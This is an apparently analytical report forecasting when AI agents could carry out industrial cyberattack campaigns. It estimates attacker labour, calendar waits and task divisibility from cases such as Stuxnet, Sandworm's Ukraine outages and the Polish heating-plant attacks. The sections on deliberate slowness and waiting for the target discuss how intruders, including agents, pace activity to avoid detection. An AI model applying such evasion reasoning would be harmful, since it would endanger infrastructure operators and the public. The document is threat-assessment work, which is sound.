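Most intrusions are detected much sooner than Volt Typhoon's. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days in the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. These cases cover many industries and are mostly intrusions into ordinary office networks. Dragos reports an average dwell time of 42 days for ransomware in industrial environments in 2025.

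| Intrusions | Statistic | Days |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant cases, 2025 | Median | 14 |
| Espionage, 2025 | Median | 122 |
| Cases involving Brickstorm, a program for keeping hidden access | Average | 393 |
| Ransomware in industrial environments, 2025 (Dragos) | Average | 42 |

The two companies' figures could describe much the same pattern, because a few very long cases raise an average but barely move a median. If nine intrusions last 14 days and a tenth lasts 294, the median is 14 days and the average is 42. The figures therefore don't show that intruders stay three times as long in industrial networks.

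Detection also affects the Dragos figure. In Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact*, the company's chief executive says that organisations able to monitor their industrial networks thoroughly detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days. He takes this as proof that better detection goes with faster response. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may also be better defended in other ways, so monitoring may explain only part of the gap. But an eightfold difference between groups of victims is hard to explain by how much work the attackers did.

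Dwell time can measure a ransomware attacker's speed because the attacker often reveals the intrusion. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the attackers told the victim about it, usually because they wanted to be paid. Spies want to stay hidden, so their dwell times depend much more on how quickly defenders find them. The overall median includes both kinds of attacker, so it can change even if neither gets faster or slower. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans working in IT jobs, and the share of espionage groups among the attackers it observed doubled from 8% to 16%.

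The long-term trend has the same problem. A press report reposted by Fixed Intel gives a median of 146 days for 2015, about ten times the current figure. Better detection and a larger share of ransomware could have lowered the median even if attackers needed as much preparation as before.

Many of the longest dwell times are probably underestimates, because older logs have often been deleted. Mandiant notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, which would not cover the first 303 days of a 393-day intrusion.

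### Whether preparation is getting shorter

Campaigns by the same group offer a better comparison than dwell times, which cannot show whether attackers now prepare faster. Sandworm, the Russian military unit to which researchers attribute the Ukrainian outages of 2015 and 2016, caused another on 10 October 2022. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes Mandiant's investigation of it. The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*.

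Sandworm was in the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to the control system for up to three months before the outage. One file used in the attack dates from 23 September. Proska and colleagues infer from these dates that Sandworm may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. This part needed less new software than the 2016 Kyiv attack, which used specialised malware, because Sandworm sent its commands through a program already installed on the control system.

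The two-month figure is uncertain. It may include weeks when nobody worked, and it leaves out anything the group learned about this control system before it got in, perhaps on equipment of its own. The file that probably held the commands might have shown how much work went into them, but the investigators could not recover it. The control software was also an outdated version, and a current one might have taken longer to attack.

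It is fairer to compare the whole 2022 campaign with the earlier ones. About four months passed between June and the outage, less than half as long as the 2015 campaign (nearly nine months) or the Kyiv campaign (roughly 11 months), counting those two from their better-supported start dates. All three start dates are uncertain, and the 2022 intrusion may have begun before June.

Sandworm also attempted less in 2022, which may be the main reason it became quicker. In 2015 and 2016, the attackers cut electricity and also disabled backup power or communication equipment, or wiped control computers. In 2022, they only sent commands to the substations and then erased data on the office network two days later. According to Proska and colleagues, an attempted blackout in April 2022, the subject of CyOTE's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022* (2025), used similarly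 pared-down malware, likely because of the faster pace of wartime operations.

Sandworm may have spent some of the four months waiting. The attack could have been ready almost three weeks before the outage, which coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Proska and colleagues suggest that Sandworm may have been holding it for a particular moment, though they lack the evidence to link the attack to the strikes.

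Criminals have almost eliminated one such wait. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as the first group increasingly installed the second group's tools during the break-in. The hand-off became faster, but the same tools still had to be written and installed.

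Other evidence suggests longer preparation. In 2025, attackers "moved beyond prepositioning" and began to map how industrial processes are controlled, according to Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026). SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* emphasises the attackers' patience. Preparation for the FrostyGoop attack on heating in Lviv, which came more than a year after Sandworm's October outage, also took about nine months. Preparation has become shorter for at least one group and one kind of attack, but there is no good evidence that it has become shorter in general.

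### If campaigns shrink while horizons grow

The argument from doubling horizons treats L, the work a campaign needs, as fixed. Suppose instead that L halves every s months while the agents' horizon H doubles every d months. The two then meet after this many months:

log₂(L/H) / (1/d + 1/s)

Sandworm's campaigns roughly halved in length over almost seven years, from 2015 to 2022. If the work required for an attack fell at the same rate and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the wait for horizons to reach it would be only about 4% shorter than if the work stayed constant. Two campaigns are far too few to establish that rate, but even if the work halved every two years, the wait would be only 13% shorter, because horizons are growing so much faster.

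The kind of attack matters much more. Nine months is about 33 times as long as the eight days at Colonial Pipeline. If the work differed by the same factor, agents would be able to carry out the shorter attack five doublings earlier, or about 18 months at the same pace. A forecast based on the 2015 outage could therefore be 18 months too late for an attack on an office network that leads a company to shut down its own plant as a precaution.

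## Why the calendar runs longer than the work

Attackers spend part of a nine-month campaign waiting, so an agent that works ten times as fast as a person would not finish it in a tenth of the time. Seven things can take up the days of a campaign: active work, work on other targets, deliberate slowness, testing on matching equipment, learning how the plant behaves, waiting for the target to do something, and waiting for a date. Several can happen at once, so this report counts each day under whatever was holding the campaign up. If attackers read manuals while they wait for test equipment to arrive, the day counts as testing, because reading faster would not make the equipment arrive sooner.

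Investigators can rarely sort real days this way, because they find dated traces with gaps between them and nearly always have to infer the reason for a gap.

### Active work and other targets

At the smaller Polish heating plant, CERT Polska dates specific activity to only five of the 12 days from 18 to 29 December 2025. On the last of those days, the attackers worked for almost five hours. They destroyed the device they had come in through and its logs, so they may have done more on the other days, but the surviving record looks like a few working sessions spread over a week and a half.

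A faster worker would shorten such sessions nearly in proportion, except where the work is already automated. CERT Polska is highly confident that the attackers automated their changes to ten network devices at the plant, and an agent can save little time on steps that a script completes in seconds. It could save more time on the slower work between those steps, such as the login attempts of 22 December, which the attackers most likely made by hand.

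Rushing can also cause delays later. The attackers failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. At the manufacturing company hit on the same day, they used a file-destroying routine that a language model had probably written. It was apparently meant to be quicker than the obvious method, but CERT Polska found it much slower. An attacker who can work faster might therefore spend some of the saved time on checking.

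Attackers also leave one target alone while they work on another. US prosecutors charged three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service over a campaign against hundreds of energy-related organisations worldwide, according to the legal news service JD Supra. If "hundreds" means 300 and the three officers did all the work, they spent about 20 hours per organisation in a working year. The split was surely less even, and others may have helped. In the Triton case, the U.S. Department of Justice says the conspirators spent February to July 2018 researching similar refineries in the United States and trying unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. The two indictments support the idea that small teams divide their time among many targets, but it is still an inference that any particular victim had a quiet month because the team was busy elsewhere.

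This kind of idleness would also shrink nearly in proportion, since an attacker could give every target its own copy of an agent. But the attacker might instead use the extra capacity to attack more targets, with each campaign taking as long as before. People would also still have to decide which intrusions to pursue, and a team that needed a week to review ten would need longer for a hundred.

### Deliberate slowness

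Stuxnet's slow pace is the best documented because its makers wrote it into the malware. The later version acted about once a month, for 15 minutes the first time and 50 minutes the next. Langner infers that the makers wanted to wear the centrifuges out and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He credits Stuxnet with delaying Iran's nuclear programme by two years. He estimates that destroying all the running centrifuges at once would have delayed it no longer, because Iran had about 4,000 running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. A faster attack would also have exposed the sabotage sooner.

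Intruders may also pace themselves to look like staff. In spring 2025, the intruder at the larger Polish plant spread the work out and kept mostly to normal business hours. CERT Polska doesn't explain the hours, which could have been the intruder's own working day. Late in the year, the attacker moved between computers by the same route as authorised users, which CERT Polska says helped to avoid suspicion. An agent could work through the night, but logins at 3 a.m. might alert a defender.

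How much of this time an agent could safely cut depends on how intruders are detected. Suppose each day inside carries a 1% chance of discovery, whatever the intruder does. An intruder who stays ninety days then has a 60% chance of being discovered, compared with 9% for one who stays nine days. If the risk comes from each action instead, the total is the same at any speed. Going slowly helps only when defenders look for unusual bursts of activity, as well-equipped ones do.

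A defence that reacts automatically removes much of the advantage of attacking faster than people can respond. On 29 December, the antivirus software at the larger plant did not recognise the attackers' data-destroying program, but another security tool had placed decoy files on the machines and stopped the program when it began to change them. Many industrial sites have no such tool. The delay that attackers add on purpose would therefore shrink only partly, by an amount that depends largely on the victim's defences.

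### Matching equipment

Falliere and colleagues think Stuxnet's attackers needed a copy of the plant's control hardware to test their code on. They say the full development cycle may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers. They call this scenario speculation based on the program's features. Langner infers a more demanding test setup, with working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty machines would have responded quite differently. Nobody has published direct evidence of the test site or of how long it took to build.

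An agent could quickly write the tests and read the results, but it could not make a supplier deliver sooner or a centrifuge wear out faster. If a test destroys a machine, the next test has to wait for a replacement.

Simulation could replace some of the testing on real equipment. If the aim is only to open breakers, a software copy of the control system may be enough, and the attacker may not need new malware. According to Proska and colleagues, Sandworm's 2022 attack probably took less time and fewer resources because it relied on software already in place. Langner points out that power plants, substations and chemical plants use similar products from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker could test once and reuse the result at many sites.

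But a simulation includes only what its builder knows about the equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two shutdowns in the Triton case happened because the malware caused a fault when it was installed. The attackers evidently had not found or fixed the fault beforehand, and it is unknown whether a better simulation would have revealed it. So the time spent on equipment shrinks only partly, and it shrinks most for crude attacks on common equipment.

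### How the process behaves

The usual evidence that attackers need months to learn a system comes from the Ukrainian outage of 2015. Robert M. Lee, one of the analysts behind the E-ISAC study, said the attackers took "six months or more to figure out these environments", according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*. The law firm Hunton's summary, *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, also puts the start of the reconnaissance about six months before the outage. The two accounts are not independent, because both go back to the same study, which E-ISAC and SANS compiled from public information. The six months in that study are dwell time, so counting all of it as learning probably overstates how much the attackers had to learn.

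An agent could read diagrams, manuals and stolen emails far faster than a person. It would also bring general engineering knowledge, which is the best reason to expect this stage to shrink a great deal. But plants have peculiarities that general knowledge may not cover. At Natanz, Iran had devised its own way of relieving excess gas pressure to keep unreliable centrifuges running, and Langner doubts that this method came from the foreign network that had supplied the centrifuge design. He argues that the attackers could not have learned enough about the plant from its network traffic and computer settings alone. Someone had to supply the rest, and an agent would need to be given the same kind of information.

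Some facts about a process also take time to appear. An attacker who wants to know how a heating system behaves in a cold spell has to wait for one or find records of an earlier one. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, the early version of Stuxnet waited approximately 30 days for the enrichment process to reach a steady state before it acted. An earlier analysis of a disabled copy, Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*, gives the condition as more than 35 days of activity in one group of machines or 297 days summed over six groups. Six groups running continuously would take about seven weeks to reach that total, so the single-group condition would normally be met first. On either account, the wait was about a month, and a faster computer would not have shortened it.

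An AI agent can speed up the reading needed to learn an industrial process, but observing the process still takes as long as the process does. An attacker who only wants to stop a machine needs much less of both, as the week of reconnaissance before the turbine stopped in Poland suggests.

### Waiting for the target

Stuxnet's makers compiled one version on the afternoon of 22 June 2009. Falliere and colleagues found that it infected four organisations with a presence in Iran, the first about 12 hours after compilation and the fourth after 26 days. Across ten initial infections in 2009 and 2010, the average time from compilation to infection was 19 days. These figures depend on the clocks of the infected computers, which may have been wrong. What happened between compilation and infection is also unknown. The makers may have used some of the time to get the program to whoever introduced it.

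A second wait followed, which nobody has dated. Langner thinks the attackers infected contractors and relied on them to eventually carry the program into the plant on their laptops and memory sticks. If so, the attackers depended on the contractors' work schedule. An intruder also depends on other people's schedules when the attack requires an administrator to log in, or a plant to install an update or stop for maintenance.

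Working faster doesn't shorten these waits, but trying several routes at once might. Of the four routes in the June 2009 infections, the first opened in half a day and the slowest took almost four weeks, so an attacker who needed only one would have waited half a day. Agents are well suited to this because an attacker can run many copies.

Using more routes to reach a target also makes an attack easier to detect. Stuxnet's later version could spread by itself within networks, which gave it more routes to the target, and by the end of September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers. Langner considers that version much easier to recognise as malicious than its predecessor, which someone had to install by hand or trigger by opening an infected file. An attacker who needs to stay hidden may therefore prefer one slow route to many quick ones, and working faster would not by itself shorten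 that wait.

### Waiting for a date

Sandworm may have waited almost three weeks before the 2022 outage, but this has not been proven. In support of this possibility, Proska and colleagues report that the missile strikes that began at the same time also hit the victim's city.

The Polish attacks all took place on one day shortly before New Year's Eve, during low temperatures and snowstorms. CERT Polska mentions the weather but doesn't claim that the attackers chose the date because of it. Whatever the reason for the date, attacking every site on the same day causes delay, because attackers who are ready at some sites have to wait until they are ready at the others.

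A faster worker cannot bring forward an invasion or a cold spell, but it could shorten the calendar duration of an attack timed to one by letting the attacker start later. Attackers who need nine months to prepare, and are unsure of that estimate, have to begin at least nine months ahead and may finish early. If they could reliably prepare in two weeks, they could begin two weeks before the date and spend almost no time waiting at the end.

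That works only if the attacker knows the date and expects to find a way in at short notice. A state that wants to be able to strike whenever a crisis begins, as the one behind Volt Typhoon apparently does, can't know the date or count on finding a way in quickly, so it would wait just as long.

### Nine months divided up

The table below illustrates how the time in a 270-day campaign might be divided. The percentages are invented because no real campaign has been documented well enough to supply them. The table compares two cases. In the first, only the active work becomes ten times faster. In the second, the time spent on other targets also falls to a tenth, and the three kinds of time that speed only partly shortens fall by half.

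| What fills the time | Share | Days | Effect of a faster worker | Days if only active work is faster | Days if everything that can shrink does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active work | 20% | 54 | Nearly in proportion | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Work on other targets | 20% | 54 | Nearly in proportion | 54 | 5.4 |
| Deliberate slowness | 10% | 27 | Partly | 27 | 13.5 |
| Matching equipment | 20% | 54 | Partly | 54 | 27 |
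| Learning the process | 10% | 27 | Partly | 27 | 13.5 |
| Waiting for the target | 10% | 27 | None | 27 | 27 |
| Waiting for a date | 10% | 27 | None | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 100% | 270 | | 221 | 119 |

In the first case the campaign falls from 270 days to 221, a cut of 18%. If f is the share of active work and k is how many times faster it becomes, the new duration as a fraction of the old one is:

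1 − f + f/k

If active work fills 20% of the calendar (f = 0.2) and becomes ten times faster (k = 10), the campaign takes 0.8 + 0.02, or 0.82, of its original time. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Even if the active work took no time, the campaign would last 216 days. The result depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured for a real campaign. If active work filled 60% of the calendar, making it ten times faster would cut the duration by 54%.

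In the second case the campaign takes 119 days, assuming that the time spent on equipment, learning and deliberate slowness halves. That assumption is a guess. The campaign would take 173 days if this time did not shrink at all, and 76 if it fell to a tenth, as the work does. An attacker who knew the date in advance and started later could save up to 27 more days. Raising the speed of the work from ten times to a hundred times would save only another ten days.

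## How many hours of human work a campaign takes

Published estimates of the work in a serious cyber campaign range from about 5,000 hours to more than 60,000, and none is based on measuring how long attackers worked. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and "thousands of hours of labor". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that labour has been the main limit on cyberattacks, because software has more weaknesses than attackers have the capacity to exploit.

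The hours of human work a campaign takes are the L in the argument from doubling horizons. People estimate them in several ways, each of which misses part of the work. They multiply a team's size by the time it worked, add up the hours each stage of an attack takes, judge the effort from the malware, trace the attackers' activity in a victim's logs, or look for staffing details in indictments and leaked documents.

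### Team size, duration and share of time

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people n by the number of weeks w, the 40 hours in a working week and the share s of their time that they spent on this campaign:

L = n × w × 40 × s

The Ukrainian campaign of 2015 lasted about 39 weeks if it began with the March email. In a campaign of that length, five people who each work four hours a week, or 10% of their time, put in 5 × 39 × 4 = 780 hours. Twenty people who each work 20 hours a week, or half their time, put in 20 × 39 × 20 = 15,600 hours.

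| Team | 10% of their time | 50% of their time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 780 hours | 3,900 hours |
| 20 people | 3,120 hours | 15,600 hours |

The largest figure is 20 times the smallest, a gap of 4.3 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap shifts the date they reach L by almost 16 months. The share of time contributes slightly more to the gap than team size does, and is harder to observe.

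All four cells use the same duration, which investigators can at least try to establish. Letting it vary as well widens the range. If the campaign began with the email of May 2014, it lasted about 82 weeks, and the larger team would have worked about 33,000 hours, making the range 42-fold, or 5.4 doublings. The formula multiplies its three inputs, so if each is double its true value, the estimate is eight times too high.

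A study written during a research fellowship in 2023, and posted on an online forum, used the same multiplication for SolarWinds. This was an espionage operation, attributed to the Russian state, that ran from October 2019 to December 2020. The attackers hid their program in an update from an American software company, and customers who installed it, including several US government departments, let them in. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. The study discounts this claim, because the executives' own companies had been breached and they had a reason to exaggerate, and assumes 200 people instead. It then assumes that each of them worked the equivalent of eight full weeks:

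200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

Eight weeks is about 13% of 14 months. The study gives no evidence for that share or for the figure of 200 people, and its estimate is meant only as an order of magnitude. The executives' figure of 1,000 people, at eight weeks each, would give 320,000 hours, and 200 people working full time for all 14 months would give about 485,000.

Even a correct total for SolarWinds would be hard to compare with the work needed to attack a power grid. The operation only stole information, so it had no equivalent of the second stage of an industrial attack, and 64,000 hours is too low as a comparison. But the operation also gave access to many organisations, so the work per victim was much less than the total.

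### Adding up the stages

Another approach is to list the stages the attackers had to complete, estimate the hours of work for each and add them up. This helps because some stages resemble legal work that people know how to time, such as testing a client's security. But published times for single stages are rare, and they tend to be calendar time rather than hours worked.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives an average of about three weeks to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. That is 120 hours for one person working full time. Stuxnet used four exploits for flaws that defenders did not know about, according to Kushner (2013), in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*. At the average rate, they would have taken 480 hours, or 5 to 9% of the total that Symantec's estimate of the core team implies for Stuxnet. The three weeks also exclude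 the search for the flaw, which may take longer than developing the exploit. A stage with a usable time estimate may therefore be a small part of the total work.

The fellowship study sets a minimum of 10,000 hours for attacks on high-value targets, including government departments and critical infrastructure. It bases this figure partly on SolarWinds and partly on a single stage of an attack, acquiring the servers through which attackers send commands and disguise their location. Its example is APT1, a Chinese espionage group with about 1,000 such servers. The study estimates, explicitly from intuition, that a network of that size takes months or years to build, and therefore at least 10,000 hours, or nearly five years of one person's full-time work. Its conclusion raises the minimum to "tens of thousands" of hours without further argument.

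A group can use the same servers in many campaigns, so counting all of that work toward one campaign overstates the hours it took. An attacker with a single target may not need 1,000 servers.

The Colonial Pipeline case also counts against 10,000 hours as a minimum for critical infrastructure. The ransom note appeared eight days after the criminals' first known login. Fitting 10,000 hours of work into eight days would take about 156 people working eight hours a day. The eight days don't include the time spent writing the ransomware, but its makers could spread that effort over many victims. The 10,000-hour figure is easier to defend as a minimum for planned physical damage, although nobody has counted the hours for any such attack in the study.

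One reader of the study suspected that 10,000 hours was too high and pointed out that the output of skilled workers varies widely. The author agreed that it varies, and said that an exceptional team might need only thousands of hours, or even hundreds, though hundreds seemed implausible, while a weak team might need hundreds of thousands. Even the range from 1,000 to 100,000 hours spans 6.6 doublings, more than the whole range in the worked example above. Because people make different amounts of progress in an hour, L is well defined only for a stated level of skill. METR defines its horizons by the time a skilled professional who is new to the job would take, but estimates of attackers' hours usually don't specify a skill level.

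### What malware reveals

Malware is often the only part of the attackers' work that outsiders can examine, so analysts take the program apart and judge how long a competent team would need to write something like it. They have made more of these estimates for Stuxnet than for any other malware.

Symantec's estimate of five to ten core developers over six months excludes testers and managers. According to Falliere and colleagues, it also excludes the people who set up test systems to mirror the plant and those who maintained the server that the program reported to. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow security company, told Kushner that a team of ten would have needed at least two or three years.

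The two companies were examining the same malware. Assuming 40-hour weeks without holidays, the highest figure is 12 times the lowest. That gap is 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the November pace.

| Estimate for Stuxnet | People | Time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 5 to 10 | 6 months | 5,200 to 10,400 |
| Schouwenberg | 10 | At least 2 to 3 years | 41,600 to 62,400 |

The estimates may disagree partly because they count different things. Symantec made its estimate in 2010, three years before it identified the older version of Stuxnet. An analysis quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) described that version's attack routine as about ten times as complex as the familiar one. Schneier had reported other early estimates, of eight to ten people for six months plus the cost of a laboratory, in an essay written before anyone had established Stuxnet's target. Those estimates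 also didn't account for the older version. Schouwenberg's longer period is closer to the known history of the campaign, but that doesn't show that ten people worked on it full time.

In the same analysis, Langner argues that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. If hours were proportional to cost, an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could have built a weapon with the same physical effect in less than half the hours. The attacker's aims alone would then account for at least one doubling of the work.

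The size of a program is a poor guide to the effort behind it, because programmers can quickly fill a large file with existing code, and work that makes a program smaller or harder to notice leaves less code to measure. Flame, a spying program that Kaspersky found after Stuxnet, was about 40 times as large. Scaling Symantec's figures for Stuxnet by size would give Flame between 208,000 and 416,000 hours, an estimate nobody has proposed. Adding separate estimates for the two programs would also count some work twice, since Kaspersky's researchers found traces of Flame in early versions of Stuxnet.

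A total in hours also doesn't show how skilled the programmers had to be. Schouwenberg thought that perhaps ten programmers in the world could have engineered the way Flame got onto computers. If he was right, the attackers could not have replaced an hour of such a person's time with any number of hours from ordinary programmers.

The largest omission from an estimate based on the malware is work that isn't reflected in the code. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief on the costs of attack and defence, finds that skilled labour dominated the costs of Stuxnet for both sides, and that the attackers' main expense was intelligence. They had to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down. Slayton argues that collecting it takes traditional espionage by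 people on the ground, which is expensive and risky. Including those hours could put the total for Stuxnet well above 62,400. A software agent could not have done this part of the work at any horizon, because it requires people to meet in person.

The method fails altogether when attackers write little software. An analyst who judged Sandworm's 2022 attack by its new malware would conclude that it took hardly any work, because the group relied on software already in place.

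### Logs, indictments and leaks

A victim's logs are the closest thing to a record of the attackers' work, since they show when somebody connected, searched or changed something. At the smaller Polish heating plant, the surviving records show specific activity on five days, including almost five hours on the last day. If the attackers worked that long on each of the five days, the total would be about 23 hours of work for one person or 47 for two.

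That is less than a hundredth of the fellowship study's minimum. The attackers destroyed some of the records, but they would have had to work hundreds of times as long as the logs show to reach 10,000 hours. The plant's logs record almost only the work done inside its network, so most of the difference must come from the attackers' earlier work at the wind farm and from whatever they wrote, studied and tested on their own premises.

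Log entries from inside the victim's network are an imprecise measure of the hours attackers worked. A script can produce an hour of entries while nobody is working, and an attacker may study for days before a single login. Simultaneous activity can suggest a minimum number of people. The near-simultaneous attacks on three Ukrainian power companies in 2015 suggest that several people were at the controls that afternoon, but they don't show how many had worked on the campaign in the months before.

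Indictments name only the people prosecutors think they have a case against, so they give a minimum number of staff, and they don't record hours. If the three officers charged over the Russian campaign against energy organisations did all the work, they had roughly 20 hours for each target. Three people have 4,680 working hours between them in 39 weeks, so 20 hours is a share of about 0.4%, far below the 10% at the bottom of the worked range. However, most of those organisations suffered no disruption, and an attack meant to cause disruption would presumably have taken more of the officers' time.

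The leaks and official statements collected in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describe whole programmes and don't show how many people worked on a typical operation or for how long. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the *Washington Post* reported on in 2013. The US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and the director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An estimate of $16 million per operation, from dividing that budget by the 231 operations, would be unreliable because the two figures are nine years apart and concern different organisations, and the budget also pays for work that belongs to no single operation.

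### RAND's attacker classes

The same RAND report contains the most widely usable scale of attackers' resources. The report, which covers the theft of AI models, sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", each defined by a number of people, a period and a budget. Its authors set the classes in consultation with security experts and describe them as thresholds along a continuum that combines money, skill, staff and existing access.

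RAND gives some of the periods only in words. In the hours below, "several" counts as four, "years" counts as three years, and a week is 40 hours of work.

| Class | Example | People | Period | Budget up to | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 32 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 160 |
| 3 | Well-known criminal groups | 10 | Several months | $1 million | About 6,900 |
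| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | 208,000 |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | About 6.2 million |

A class 3 operation falls within the range of 780 to 15,600 hours. A class 4 operation is 13 times the top of that range, and RAND places many of the leading state-sponsored groups in class 4. If the table were a record of labour, it would mean that a state attack on a power grid takes about 200,000 hours.

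RAND's definitions don't support that reading. Each class covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of the stated size, so the definitions compare capability and set an upper limit on it. A state group can run an operation as capable as a year's work by 100 people with far fewer hours of work, because it already has infrastructure and tools that the hypothetical team would have to build.

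The budgets also don't fit the headcounts well. In class 4, $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 per person per year, which has to cover equipment as well as pay. Classes 3 and 5 allow about $300,000. At that rate, the class 4 budget would pay for about 33 people, or 69,000 hours, a third of the figure in the table. A factor of three matters little for the scale's purpose, which is to help companies decide how well to defend themselves, but it changes a forecast by 1.6 doublings of the task horizon.

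Choosing the wrong class matters much more, because the hours rise about thirtyfold, or 4.9 doublings, from class 3 to class 4 and again from class 4 to class 5. A forecaster who places an attacker one class too high would set the date when task horizons match the required hours about a year and a half too late.

RAND notes that for a state with existing infrastructure, one more attack costs much less than starting from scratch, because the state maintains and reuses its capabilities. This affects every estimate of L. Suppose a group spends 10,000 hours on tools and servers, then 1,000 hours on each of 20 targets. If all the initial work is counted toward the first campaign, that campaign takes 11,000 hours and each later one takes 1,000. If the initial work is spread evenly across all 20 campaigns, each takes 1,500 hours.

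All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An attacker who gives agents a finished set of tools needs them to do only the 1,000 hours of work, while an attacker who starts with nothing needs them to do the 11,000, which is 3.5 doublings more. If task length were all that mattered, agents with shorter horizons would therefore be useful first to already well-equipped groups.

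### From hours of work to elapsed time

Once there is an estimate of the work, the fellowship study turns it into elapsed time with a division:

T = W / (N × V)

Here W is the human work in hours, N is the number of agents and V is each agent's speed as a multiple of a person's. If W is 10,000 hours, either one agent working 100 times as fast as a person or 100 agents working at human speed would finish in 100 hours, a little over four days.

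The study counts an attack as feasible if it takes between one and 100 days. An attack requiring 10,000 hours of work would need an N × V of about 4 to finish in 100 days and about 417 to finish in one day. Part of the time saved comes from working around the clock. A single agent at human speed would need about 60 weeks, while a person working 40 hours a week would need 250.

Uncertainty about the hours of human work causes proportional uncertainty about how long agents would take. Ten agents that each work five times as fast as a person would need about 16 hours for the 780-hour campaign and 13 days for the 15,600-hour one.

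The formula rests on two strong assumptions. One is that the agents are as capable as people at everything the campaign requires. According to the study, this means very advanced systems of a kind that did not exist when it was published. The formula does not include the time horizon H, so T measures how fast agents work if they can already do the work, but not whether any agent can. If an agent cannot complete some step, adding copies or speed does not help, and T has no meaning for the campaign as a whole.

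The other assumption is that the work divides perfectly among the agents. The formula implies that 10,000 agents working at human speed could finish 10,000 hours of work in one hour, but some steps cannot start until others have produced their results. The formula also leaves out the effort of coordinating the agents. T also excludes any time spent waiting for equipment, for the target or for a particular date.

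The answer changes a great deal if the first assumption is relaxed even slightly. Suppose agents can do 9,000 of the 10,000 hours, and a team of five people has to do the rest. With N × V at 50, the agents finish their part in seven and a half days. The five people, working 40 hours a week, need five weeks for theirs. Ten times as many agents would finish their part in less than a day, but the people would still need five weeks.

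## Whether a campaign is one long task or many short ones

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up without talking to each other. When measuring time horizons, a task counts as long only if people cannot split it this way. METR's example of a task that really takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can understand.

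By this rule, the total hours in a campaign don't determine the horizon an agent would need. The estimate of 10,000 hours for attacks on high-value targets could describe one long task, thousands of short ones or, much more likely, a mixture.

### Which parts of a campaign divide

Work on separate targets divides most easily. In the Ukrainian outage of 2015, attackers operated three control systems, and three people could have learned one each. Four programmers could each have written one of Stuxnet's four exploits, making four tasks of about 120 hours instead of one of 480.

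Testing an attack on a copy of the plant is much closer to METR's debugging example. When a test goes wrong, the tester has to know which explanations the earlier tests ruled out. Planning a particular physical effect is also hard to divide, because the plan depends on the equipment, the safety system and the operators' likely response all at once. An attacker who only wants to switch something off can skip most of that planning, so attacking the same plant may involve a long indivisible task or only short ones, depending on the attacker's goal.

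The table sorts the parts of a campaign by this test. The sorting is a judgement based on the documented cases, because nobody has measured how divisible a real campaign is.

| Part of the campaign | How well it divides | What later work needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying possible targets | Well, by target | The choice of target and the reasons for it |
| Reading stolen documents | Well, until someone has to combine the findings | An accurate picture of the plant |
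| Exploring the victim's network | Partly, because each discovery affects the next step | A record of what the intruder found and changed |
| Planning the physical effect | Poorly | The assumptions behind the plan |
| Testing and correcting | Poorly | The explanations that failed tests ruled out |
| Striking many sites | Well, by site | A shared schedule |

### The critical path

Even work that divides well may have to happen in a certain order. The critical path is the longest chain, in working hours, of steps that must each wait for the one before.

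If ten people share 10,000 hours of work equally, each works 1,000 hours. This guarantees a chain of dependent work at least 1,000 hours long only if all ten work throughout and each hour's work depends on the hour before. If the work consists of 10,000 independent one-hour searches, the longest chain is one hour. If the ten instead take turns on a single sequence of steps, with nine of them idle at any moment, the chain is the full 10,000 hours.

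The critical path limits how much extra workers can help. If L is the total work, C the critical path, N the number of agents and V their speed as a multiple of a person's, the time they need is at least the larger of these two quantities:

L / (N × V) and C / V

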